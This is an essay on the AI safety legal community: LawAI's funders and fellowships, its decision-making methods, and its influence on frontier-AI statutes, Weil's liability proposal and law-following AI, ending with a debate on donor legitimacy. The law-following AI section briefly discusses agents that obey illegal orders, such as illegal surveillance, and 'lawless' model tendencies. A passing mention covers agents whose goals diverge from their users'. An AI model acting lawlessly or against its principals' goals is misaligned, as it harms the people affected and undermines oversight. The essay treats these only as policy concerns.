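Funders paid for legal work on advanced AI before the community had its own organization. In May 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended about $1.5 million for a fellowship, research and meetings at UCLA's law school, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law*.

The largest early funder of the Legal Priorities Project on record was the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. It provided about three-quarters of the money the project had received by July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry. The rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and from EA Funds, which pools donations. Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed in November 2022, and he was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

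Open Philanthropy's grants included general support in June 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project*, and a separate grant for the summer fellowship. Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy* records a larger grant to another group. The last two rows of the table come from tax filings compiled on Grantable's web page *Legal Priorities Inc*. Legal Priorities Inc is still LawAI's legal name.

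| Funder | Recipient and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | UCLA School of Law, fellowship, research and meetings (2017) | $1,536,222 |
| Future Fund | Legal Priorities Project (to July 2022) | Nearly $1.2 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Legal Priorities Project (to July 2022) | Over $260,000 |
| EA Funds | Legal Priorities Project (to July 2022) | Over $130,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Legal Priorities Project, general support (2023) | $170,000 |
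| Open Philanthropy | Legal Priorities Project, summer fellowship | $75,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Vista Institute, running costs and field-building | $846,265 |
| National Philanthropic Trust | LawAI (2023–2024) | $5,008,689 |
| Vanguard Charitable | LawAI (2024) | $245,000 |

The National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable mainly run donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into such a fund, takes the tax deduction and later recommends which charities should get the money. The tax filing names the fund's sponsor but not the donor. These two sponsors account for more than 95 percent of the $5.5 million in grants that Grantable lists for 2021 to 2024. LawAI says in its annual report that it relies on "a diverse group of organizations and individuals" but does not name them. The $5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust could have come from one donor or many. Olin's support,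 by contrast, was clear because law schools put the foundation's name on their programs.

Grantable's list is also incomplete. LawAI took in $7.85 million in 2024 alone, according to ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, so the list omits more than $2 million of its income. The list probably includes some grants twice under different names. For example, it shows $75,000 in 2024 from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, which matches the summer fellowship grant. The sums therefore can't be added up reliably, and they don't show who LawAI's main funder is.

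LawAI's spending more than doubled from $2.06 million in 2024 to $5.1 million in 2025, when about 71 percent of it went to staff. It ended 2024 with about $6 million in assets, enough for nearly three years at its 2024 rate of spending but little more than a year at its 2025 rate. By comparison, the 1993 budget of Manne's entire center was worth roughly $2 million in 2025 prices.

### Summer and winter fellowships

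Most people enter LawAI's training programs through a seasonal fellowship. The fellowship received 638 applications in 2024 and 6,089 in 2025. Fellows may be students, practicing lawyers or professors, and they don't need to have worked on AI before.

The terms have become more generous. LawAI says the first winter fellowship, from January to May 2026, was remote and paid $1,500 a week. For summer 2027, it is offering $2,000 a week for ten weeks on US law, plus $10,000 for fellows who move to Washington, bringing their total to $30,000. LawAI says the Legal Frontiers track is mostly remote, pays $1,800 a week in the United States, and is open to law and economics among other methods.

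Seasonal fellows choose their topics with a mentor, and their projects should fit LawAI's mission. Early in the selection process, applicants answer questions about their "perspective on AI development and its implications for society, law, and policy." LawAI doesn't say how it scores the answers.

Former fellows have gone to the US Department of Commerce, the UK's AI Security Institute, AI companies, universities and think tanks. In 2025, two of LawAI's former research scholars joined the European AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Two more former scholars and a former summer fellow had accepted jobs there for 2026.

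Henry Thompson, a former LawAI fellow, connects the community directly to Manne's. He earned a doctorate in economics at George Mason University and now teaches at the University of Mississippi. At LawAI he built a simple model of AI agents whose goals differ from those of the people they serve. In the model, ordinary constraints such as limited budgets and government penalties can still lead these agents to behave normally. Becker similarly argued that the right penalty can deter criminals without changing what they want.

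Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* recommends LawAI to donors partly because people it trained have reached "positions of policy influence." The list of jobs is impressive, but like the Olin Foundation's count of its former Yale fellows, it doesn't show whether the fellows would have reached those jobs anyway. LawAI received 6,089 applications in one year, and some applicants already have excellent credentials. One featured fellow had been a lawyer at the State Department and had clerked for two federal judges. To find out what the fellowship adds, LawAI could compare fellows with applicants it narrowly turned down, of whom there should be plenty.

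### The academic fellowship

In 2026 LawAI advertised its first Law & AI Academic Fellowship, for people who want to become professors at American law schools. The post lasts two years, with a possible third, and pays $130,000 a year. It is an alternative to the visiting posts and fellowships that law schools use to prepare candidates for permanent jobs. Fellows spend most of their time writing articles for law journals and don't have to teach. LawAI gives each one a mentor from among its affiliated professors and arranges practice interviews. The application deadline was July 31, 2026, so it is too early to know whether fellows will get faculty jobs.

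LawAI chooses fellows partly on how well their research interests match its own. It expects AI to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and asks whether a candidate's interests are "well-scoped to address changes of this magnitude." It suggests subjects including liability, biosecurity, tax, labor law and antitrust, and lists methods as varied as law and economics, conservative legal thought and critical legal studies.

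Once it has hired the fellows, LawAI makes five commitments to them:

- It will not let external funders direct or veto fellows' research, or influence who becomes a fellow. A footnote adds that some LawAI employees have donated to it in the past and may influence hiring.
- Fellows have "sole authority" over their questions, methods and conclusions. Staff can propose topics or comment on drafts, and fellows may ignore the advice.
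- Fellows submit their scholarship for publication without LawAI's prior approval.
- Fellows don't have to do consulting for LawAI or its clients, paid or unpaid. They can also choose a complete separation from that work, so that nobody asks them to do it.
- Fellows may disagree with LawAI. It encourages them to reach their own conclusions, including ones that criticize its positions or those of its funders.

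Fellows must also sign an agreement on confidentiality and intellectual property. It exempts their scholarship, teaching materials and anything they produce outside the fellowship, unless these contain LawAI's confidential information.

Like the Olin Foundation, LawAI has the most influence when it chooses whom to fund. It has committed in writing to leaving fellows free after that, so they can point to the commitment if anyone pressures them. But if LawAI mostly hires people who already expect AI to transform society, it can leave them entirely free and still increase the number of law professors with that view.

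Fellows in Olin's program for aspiring professors, however, normally spent their year at a law school, where most of the faculty didn't share the donor's politics. A LawAI fellow, by contrast, is LawAI's employee and must spend at least a month each year with its staff. A third year depends on "strong performance" and available funds. Fellows have written permission to criticize proposals that LawAI favors, but some may still hesitate to do so. They also have a reason to show independence, because the law schools that decide whether to offer them permanent jobs may distrust scholarship that seems to follow a sponsor's line. LawAI acknowledges that hiring committees will want assurance that fellows' work is independent.

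### How the Legal Priorities Project made decisions

To study the community, Bliss observed 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project over five months in 2021 and 2022 and read its internal documents. Over three years he interviewed 53 people, including the project's staff, affiliates and summer fellows, as well as advocates at other organizations. He also attended more than twenty conferences and workshops.

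He explains that he agrees existential risk matters, joined the project's strategy discussions after his fieldwork, and invited participants to comment on a draft. LawAI now lists him as a research affiliate. His descriptions of how members made decisions are detailed and include some awkward admissions. His praise, such as his remark that the group questioned its own assumptions far more than academics do, calls for more caution because he was not a detached observer.

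Bliss calls the group's approach the "priorities methodology". Most public interest lawyers start with a cause or a client. The project's members started by asking which problem in the world they should work on, and compared the candidates on three criteria:

1. Importance: how many people the problem affects, and how badly.
2. Neglect: how little attention it already gets, since the first efforts on a problem usually achieve more than later ones.
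3. Tractability: how much the group could realistically achieve.

When Bliss began his study, the project was working on engineered pandemics. An outbreak could kill enormous numbers of people, governments were paying little attention, and lawsuits over unsafe laboratories looked feasible. Members considered AI important and neglected but thought lawyers could do less about it. They moved to AI when new legal and political opportunities appeared.

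Members chose a strategy by working backward from a final goal, which one internal document described as a world where "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded." The document acknowledged that this was "far too vague" to guide decisions, so members asked what would have to happen first. One chain began with policymakers knowing and valuing research on existential risk. To achieve this, the project needed relationships with policymakers, and it needed affiliates to take up careers in policy. Both required contacts at organizations already doing such work. Former LawAI scholars now work at the European AI Office, which is the kind of result this plan was meant to produce.

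Members also asked what would happen if they did nothing. For example, before commenting on a United Nations declaration on future generations, they debated at length whether their comments would change anything and whether staff would do more good working on something else.

Some participants compared their spending with the cost of saving a child from a preventable illness, which they put at about $5,000. Suppose the project spends $5,000 on a workshop to help prevent a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people now alive. The workshop does more good than giving the same amount to a health charity if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 8 billion. If future people count too, an even smaller reduction is enough. This reasoning resembles the Hand formula, and it explains why the method so readily favors existential risk. But nobody can measure whether a workshop reduced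 the risk by one in a billion, did nothing or made things worse. As Bliss notes, success in this field means that something doesn't happen, and advocates can rarely show that they prevented it.

### Uncertainty and dissent

Members expected each other to admit doubt. One told Bliss that "anyone who comes across as overly certain will be greeted with suspicion." They often announced that they had "updated" their views after learning something new, and spent long meetings debating whether existential risk deserved priority at all. Some complained that this could paralyze the group, because an organization has to stay on one course for a while.

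Participants said they often played down the language of uncertainty when trying to persuade outsiders. One explained that policymakers "will not like it" and that advocates "need to speak a different dialect with them." Anyone who briefs a busy official has to simplify, but an official who hears only the simplified version may not realize how unsure the advocates are.

Members routinely asked for a round of counterarguments in meetings, and some organizations in the wider movement gave prizes for the best criticism of their priorities. Meetings at the project were also friendly and opened with a round of achievements and thanks. Bliss thinks this warmth made criticism easier to accept, though one participant worried that people might become too nice to object. Critics of effective altruism say the movement welcomes debate about details but resists challenges to its method or its focus on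 AI.

Members were also reluctant to identify with a group, and many qualified even the label "effective altruist". They feared that loyalty would make it harder to change their minds. For similar reasons they were wary of building a mass movement, which usually needs strong emotions and a clear enemy. Research on earlier social movements suggests that lawyers achieve more, and are more accountable, when they work alongside many supporters. Bliss sees this as the community's central tension, because recruiting those supporters might require the certainty and group loyalty that members were trying to avoid.

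### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

Lawyers normally take instructions from a client. The project's members thought future generations had the most at stake, but, as one member put it, future people "don't get to chime in because: no time travel." Some members rejected the idea that they represented future people at all, since nobody can act for a client who can't communicate.

Members had two ways around this problem. They assumed that future people would want survival and a basic level of well-being, whatever else they valued. They also wanted to avoid irreversible choices, so that later generations could decide for themselves. Preventing extinction serves both aims. Choosing between two AI bills is harder, because people who agree about survival can disagree about which bill makes it more likely.

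They disagreed about how much they owed to people alive today. One thought it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of living people, who tend to ignore small risks and distant generations. Most thought they were also accountable to living people, partly because a catastrophe would kill many of them. Several feared they might end up serving their own interests if they answered only to future generations, who can't object.

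Members also worried about the community's makeup. The roughly twelve people at the project's general meetings came from six regions of the world, but the wider community was disproportionately white, male and educated at elite universities. Efforts to broaden it could resemble persuasion. A Kenyan member ran an eleven-week fellowship for around sixty law students in Nairobi. Some at first found the focus on the far future "almost ridiculous", given the poverty and corruption around them. In his survey at the end, the fellows ranked people in the far future as the cause deserving the most concern, but this result is hard to interpret because he had also taught the course.

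### Since the fieldwork

According to Bliss, the Legal Priorities Project was the only legal organization in the world devoted to existential risk when he wrote. It had already moved from pandemics to AI after its members decided they could do more there, and one participant told Bliss that anyone who proved AI safety was not a big risk "would be celebrated." Changing direction again would now be much harder, because the organization is now called LawAI, has hired staff to work on AI law, and has donors who presumably gave for that purpose.

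Some of the older habits survive in LawAI's public documents. In the advertisement for its academic fellowship, LawAI asks for people who will convey how uncertain they are. The operating principles in its *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* include the aim to "pursue transformative impact over incremental gains," which recalls the search for the most important problem. LawAI's main theme in 2026 is "radical optionality," or keeping several courses open while the future of AI is uncertain. Members of the project told Bliss they wanted to keep options open for future generations. LawAI now applies a similar idea to governments, which it thinks should build the expertise and legal powers to respond later without committing too early.

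These documents can't show whether staff still argue with one another as freely as they did in 2022. Bliss watched about a dozen people who talked every week, but LawAI expected to grow by half in 2026, to about 42 people.

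## What AI safety lawyers have changed in law so far

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. The European Union also has rules. These laws address dangers the AI safety legal community has long worried about, but it is hard to show how much of their wording came from its members. LawAI says it drafted model legislation in 2025 while advising state and federal legislatures, but it doesn't name the bills.

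The best evidence of influence would be a statute that uses wording from an earlier draft by one of these lawyers. Testimony and written comments are weaker evidence, because lawmakers may ignore them. A citation shows only that somebody knew of the work, and a former fellow's job in a government office shows only access. If a law merely resembles a paper, the ideas in both may come from the same earlier source.

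### Defining a frontier model

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models, often called frontier models, need a test that companies can apply before release. Most have chosen the amount of computing used in training. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion fragments, takes about 10^26 operations. That is the threshold in California and New York. The EU's threshold is 10^25, one-tenth as much.

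In July 2023 the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a computing threshold as one simple way to define frontier models, and gave 10^26 operations as an example. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was the lead author, and Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI and now LawAI's director of research, was a co-author. That October President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The matching number and close timing suggest that the paper may have influenced the order, but employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also helped write the paper. Officials could also have reached the same number independently by looking for a round figure just above the computing used to train the largest existing models.

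State senator Scott Wiener used the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, which he introduced in California in February 2024. The bill also required that a model cost more than $100 million to train. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, was one of the bill's official sponsors, and its lawyer Nathan Calvin worked on it. This is the clearest case of an AI safety lawyer working on a major bill for one of its sponsors, although the threshold was already in Biden's order. LawAI's paper on defining a "frontier model", dated September 2024 on the EA Forum, came too late to be the source of the threshold.

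Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that month and asked a group of experts for a report. LawAI commented on the draft in April 2025, covering definitions, whistleblowers, liability and insurance. LawAI says it recommended substantive changes and was "satisfied" with the final version in June. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, the report clearly informed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. So LawAI's comments could have influenced the statute through the report. But LawAI doesn't say which changes the experts made at its suggestion, and the experts also received comments from many other people.

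SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk, according to a California Assembly analysis, includes contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million in an earlier version. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports critics' worry that companies will stay just below the cutoffs, and observes that much of the law writes down what companies already claim to do. The leading companies had been publishing safety plans since 2023, so they are partly responsible for the law's content.

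New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the two laws now have the same scope, except that New York's requires a connection to the state and exempts academic research. New York's definition therefore came most directly from California's statute. Illinois went further than both with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026).

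In Europe, members of the community had official roles. Anderljung was a vice-chair for the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on drafting the same chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. But the Act already contained the 10^25 threshold when this work began, and the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs were unhappy with it. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. They needed the European Commission to change it.

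### Making developers pay for near misses

In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil argues that because a company can't pay for a catastrophe, courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

Suppose a company's AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but if the company could pay at most $100 billion, its expected liability is only $100,000. It has no financial reason to prevent the other $9.9 million in expected harm. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $100 million accident. If a court would add $990 million in punitive damages in that smaller case, the company would face the missing $9.9 million in expected liability (0.01 × $990 million) before any catastrophe happened.

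Weil's method depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If it is one in 100,000, the punitive damages rise to $9.9 billion, or 99 times the compensation. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. The method works only if the precautions that prevent the small accident also prevent the large one.

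No legislature or court is known to have adopted this formula. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek punitive damages, but under the state's ordinary rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud. Wiener gave up liability after the veto, and has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

The bill closest to Weil's wider argument is the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025). It would have made developers pay when their AI injured someone who wasn't using it, if a person who behaved the same way would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. The victim would not have had to prove that the developer was careless. In a statement the Assembly published, Weil called it a "balanced, innovation-friendly bill", which shows that he supported it but not that he wrote it. Its main rule resembles his case for strict liability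 more than his formula for punitive damages.

A committee held the Senate version for further study in March 2025 (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025). Representatives introduced the House version again in February 2026, and it was still in committee in April. TechNet, a technology industry group, testified against it, arguing that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety because careful developers pay too (Gilrein, 2026). This is mistaken economics, because a developer who must pay for accidents still saves money by preventing any that cost less to prevent than to compensate. TechNet's objection to the broad definition of "developer" is stronger, since the definition includes people who only fine-tune someone else's model.

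Courts have begun to decide who pays for harm from AI, but in cases brought by lawyers outside the AI safety community. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed, and treated the chatbot app as a product for some of her claims. Her lawyers relied on ordinary product liability and negligence law.

### AI agents that obey the law

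LawAI's most distinctive idea concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse to use illegal methods when carrying out lawful ones. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, but today's models can read statutes and cases directly, so an agent could look up the law as a lawyer does.

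The law would place duties on the AI agent itself without giving it rights. O'Keefe and colleagues call such an entity a "legal actor". Some object that AI is only a tool, and that we blame the stabber and not the knife. They reply that if a knife could sense an imminent murder and retract its blade, requiring it to do so would be reasonable. Developers and users could still be liable for harm.

The argument applies most strongly to governments. An official who wants to spy illegally on opponents now needs employees to help, and some will refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent that does whatever its user wants removes that obstacle. Suing afterward often fails because legal immunities protect officials and the state.

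Designers could instead give agents moral values, but someone would have to choose them. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, reply that law comes from democratic institutions and that courts can settle disputes about its meaning. In a functioning democracy, this is a good reason to prefer law, but it is much weaker where the government writes oppressive laws, since an obedient agent would enforce those too.

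More than forty scholars discussed the idea's problems at the workshop. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. An agent also needs a theory of interpretation, because a statute's words may conflict with its purpose. An agent that learned that men commit more violent crimes might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) also questions the technical side of the proposal.

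In one study described in the proceedings, researchers asked language models whether someone had been negligent. Like human jurors, the models gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. An agent that copied jurors' judgment would therefore not be applying the Hand formula, which many scholars think the law should use.

Developers have adopted something similar, but probably not because of the article. Anthropic's 2023 principles for its Claude models favored answers less associated with illegal activity, and OpenAI's February 2025 rules required its models to comply with applicable laws. Both came before the article, though O'Keefe had posted an informal version of the idea in 2022 and had worked at OpenAI, so some earlier influence is possible. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the companies' rules as a sign that law-following AI is practical, but say it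 is unclear how well the models obey them.

The most likely case of influence on lawmakers is one line in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code lists "lawlessness" among ten tendencies that companies should treat as possible sources of risk. It defines a model as lawless if it doesn't take reasonable account of the duties the law would place on a person in its position, or of other people's legally protected interests. This is very close to LawAI's idea, and Winter advised on the chapter. However, the words were already in the second draft in 2024, and nobody has said publicly who wrote them. Under the code, companies assessing risks should consider whether their models might act lawlessly, but they don't have to build agents that obey the law. Winter recommended such a requirement to a European Parliament committee in July 2025, but no known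 bill contains one.

American legislation uses a related idea. SB 1047 counted some AI behavior as a critical harm if it would be a crime for a human. SB 53 is narrower, covering murder, assault, extortion and theft. Both place the duties on developers. O'Keefe and colleagues cite SB 1047 as support, so the scholars borrowed from the bill.

No court is known to have adopted law-following AI. The American Law Institute lists the article by O'Keefe and colleagues on one of its websites, alongside other material on civil liability for AI. The institute published the negligence test that Hand later made famous, so its attention could matter one day, but listing an article isn't endorsing it. So far, the proposal has most clearly influenced other scholars. For example, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) extends it to legal principles and methods.

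### Federal bills and the Anthropic draft

| Measure | Status in 2026 | Strongest evidence of the community's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A safety group sponsored it and its lawyer worked on it |
| California SB 53 | In force since January | LawAI commented on the report behind it |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended in March, due to take effect in January 2027 | Resemblance, mostly by way of California |
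| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | None shown |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, with enforcement of the underlying rules due from August | Official roles in drafting |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | In committee in April | Weil endorsed the 2025 version |

Federal law could override all four surviving state measures. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. LawAI briefed congressional staff and argued that the moratorium might break a Senate rule against unrelated provisions in such bills. The Senate parliamentarian let a revised version stay in the bill, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. LawAI may have helped senators understand the moratorium, but its main procedural argument didn't defeat the plan.

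President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. By late April 2026, federal agencies had missed several of its deadlines, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). A president can order the Justice Department to sue a state but can't repeal the state's statute by executive order.

Congress has more power to override state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. A Senate draft would also override state laws, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block dangerous models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these proposals had become law by late October.

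AI companies also write bills. On October 16, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, explained that congressional offices had wanted to see its policy ideas as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). SB 53 uses the same figures.

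Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both require outside evaluators and override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under Anthropic's version, the evaluators would not need a license. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm to the developer. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security and automated AI research.

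LawAI's Charlie Bullock warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, said that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Cimino conceded that the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. AI safety lawyers seem to have had some effect on a company's draft within days, though not on a law. Other critics also objected, so the lawyers were not solely responsible.

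### Statutes and precedents

There is no evidence that the AI safety legal community has changed court doctrine. Law and economics had its greatest success in changing doctrine, and Supreme Court justices cited its scholars by name. The comparison is a little unfair because LawAI is only about seven years old. Judges also can't rule on who pays for an AI catastrophe until somebody has been harmed, and this community wants to act before that happens.

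Legislation has been faster. The 10^26 threshold went from a paper to a presidential order in three months and to a California statute in a little over two years. The economists' free-rider argument for letting manufacturers restrict their dealers took 17 years to get from Telser's 1960 article to the *Sylvania* decision. Much of the difference is political. Legislators wanted to act on AI after ChatGPT and needed a definition quickly, while few people outside antitrust were demanding new rules for television dealers.

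It is less clear how long these changes will last. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed, but the threshold survived because California had copied it. Precedents can last, as *Sylvania* has for almost fifty years, but the decision it overruled lasted only ten. Statutes can also last a long time, and the Sherman Act has been in force since 1890, partly because its vague wording lets judges change the rules without Congress. Judges can't do the same with a threshold set at a fixed number of operations, and the EU's chairs and vice-chairs were worried about the EU's threshold before enforcement began.

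State statutes are probably easier to reverse at present than a Supreme Court precedent like *Sylvania*. One act of Congress could displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois on the same day. To undo *Sylvania*, opponents would need a suitable case and five willing justices, or a majority in Congress. But Congress could also override state courts' rulings on AI. Anthropic's draft, for example, would have stopped both state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

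The Senate's proposed duty of care could combine the two routes. If Congress told AI companies to take reasonable care without defining it, judges would have to work out the details case by case, as they did under the Sherman Act. They would have to decide how much a company should spend to prevent a disaster whose probability nobody can measure. Weil and O'Keefe have written about that kind of problem, so far mostly for other scholars and for legislators.

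## Whether donor-funded legal work on AI is legitimate

Few people who live under the new AI laws have heard of the lawyers who advised on them or the donors who paid those lawyers. Even if the advice was good, whether it is legitimate depends on how much influence private donors should have over rules that bind everyone.

### Unequal influence over public rules

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, treats philanthropy as an exercise of power. He told Carver, in *State-Sponsored Empire Building*, that big donations and large foundations are "the most problematic for a democracy". His book *Just Giving* (2018) appeals to the ideal of "equal opportunity for political influence", as quoted in Philanthropy Roundtable's critical review, *Plutocrats or Pluralists?*. Every citizen has one vote, but only rich citizens can also employ lawyers to draft model bills and brief congressional staff.

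The tax system adds to the inequality. If a donor's taxes fall by 35 cents for every dollar given, a gift of $1 million costs the donor $650,000. The Treasury loses the other $350,000, but the donor alone decides what the whole million is for.

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropy can damage democracy even when donors mean well and their projects succeed. In a Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she gives the example of the Gates Foundation, which offered money to states applying for federal education grants if they could show that they shared the foundation's priorities. This gave rich people leverage over a decision that she thinks belongs to voters, even though nobody took a bribe and the officials presumably wanted more money for their schools.

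Rules for frontier AI fit her description of "outcomes that affect people in common" better than most charitable projects do. But LawAI has less leverage than the Gates Foundation had, because a legislator who rejects its draft bill loses free expert help but not a grant. Losing that help matters most in an office where nobody else understands the subject.

Saunders-Hastings also worries about paternalism, by which she means influencing people for their own good because one thinks they would choose badly. This worry applies less to AI law, because a rule that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model protects other people from the company and isn't based on a belief that anyone is a poor judge of their own interests. A donor is more likely to be paternalistic toward the group it funds, as in Francis's account of movement capture.

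She suggests limiting the tax deduction to unrestricted gifts. A gift for LawAI's general support would qualify, but one reserved for its summer fellowship would not. The reform would change little here, because everything LawAI does concerns law and AI. A donor who cares about that subject doesn't need to attach conditions.

### Plural funding and neglected causes

One reply is that American giving already comes from a wide range of donors. *Doing Good and Doing Well*, in the Claremont Review of Books, reports that individuals gave about $327 billion of the $485 billion that charities received in 2021, much of it in modest sums, while large foundations gave $91 billion. The reviewer adds that progressive foundations outspend conservative ones by at least 20 to 1.

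National funding totals are a poor guide to a single small field, because one donor can dominate it whatever larger foundations spend elsewhere, as the Future Fund did in the Legal Priorities Project's early years. Having many funders would be a good defense of donor-funded work on AI law if those funders were unconnected and held different views, but so far the known donors have mostly come from effective altruism.

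Donors who pay for articles and draft bills still have to persuade someone. Their opponents can respond to published drafts and speak at public hearings, as TechNet did when it testified against Rhode Island's liability bill. But opponents may never find out what donor-funded lawyers told a senator's staff in a private briefing, and then they can't answer it.

Defenders can also cite the long record of privately funded rights litigation. When the Garland Fund paid for the NAACP's legal plan, Southern states were keeping most Black citizens from voting. Rich donors' money partly made up for political power those citizens should already have had. It would be odd to call the lawsuits illegitimate because the legislatures of the time had not approved them.

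That record is a stronger defense of private funding in general than of AI safety law. The NAACP had members who could complain, and its lawyers needed real plaintiffs. An AI safety group can write a model bill without members or plaintiffs. Most adults whom an AI catastrophe would kill can already vote, so they have a way to be heard that Black Southerners lacked.

Reich himself defends some foundations. In *Book Forum on Reich's Just Giving* (Reich 2018), he quotes the historian Stanley Katz, who recalled that Reich had once treated the relief of poverty as the only justifiable goal of giving. In *Just Giving*, Reich allows a wider role. He argues that foundations answer to neither voters nor customers, which makes them a problem for democracy but also lets them fund long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid. The public can later decide which results to adopt.

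AI safety law fitted that description well in 2020. Preventing a catastrophe would benefit billions of people, but none of them had much reason to hire a lawyer to work on it. By 2026, several governments had staff working on the problem and AI companies were spending heavily on the politics of regulation. Donors can no longer say that everyone else ignores the problem, only that few others fund independent legal research on it.

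### Funders with shares in AI companies

Some funders of AI safety work have owned part of the industry that its advocates want to regulate. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

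He was not the only funder to invest in Anthropic. In May 2021, the company announced its first large funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million the following year. Money from all three men also reached LawAI or its predecessor.

Donors who move their shares to a nonprofit no longer stand to gain personally, but the nonprofit still has a financial interest in the company. Suppose it holds $5 billion in Anthropic stock and Congress passes a law that lowers the company's value by 10 percent. The nonprofit would have $500 million less to give away, about a hundred times what LawAI spent in 2025. Its officers might sincerely believe that they could do more good with the money than the law would.

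Owning Anthropic shares doesn't determine whether a funder will favor strict AI laws, since a strict law could hurt Anthropic or hurt its competitors more. Moskovitz has publicly told Anthropic and its rivals to slow down, which is hard to explain as an attempt to raise the share price. Still, outsiders can't judge a conflict of interest without knowing who holds the stock.

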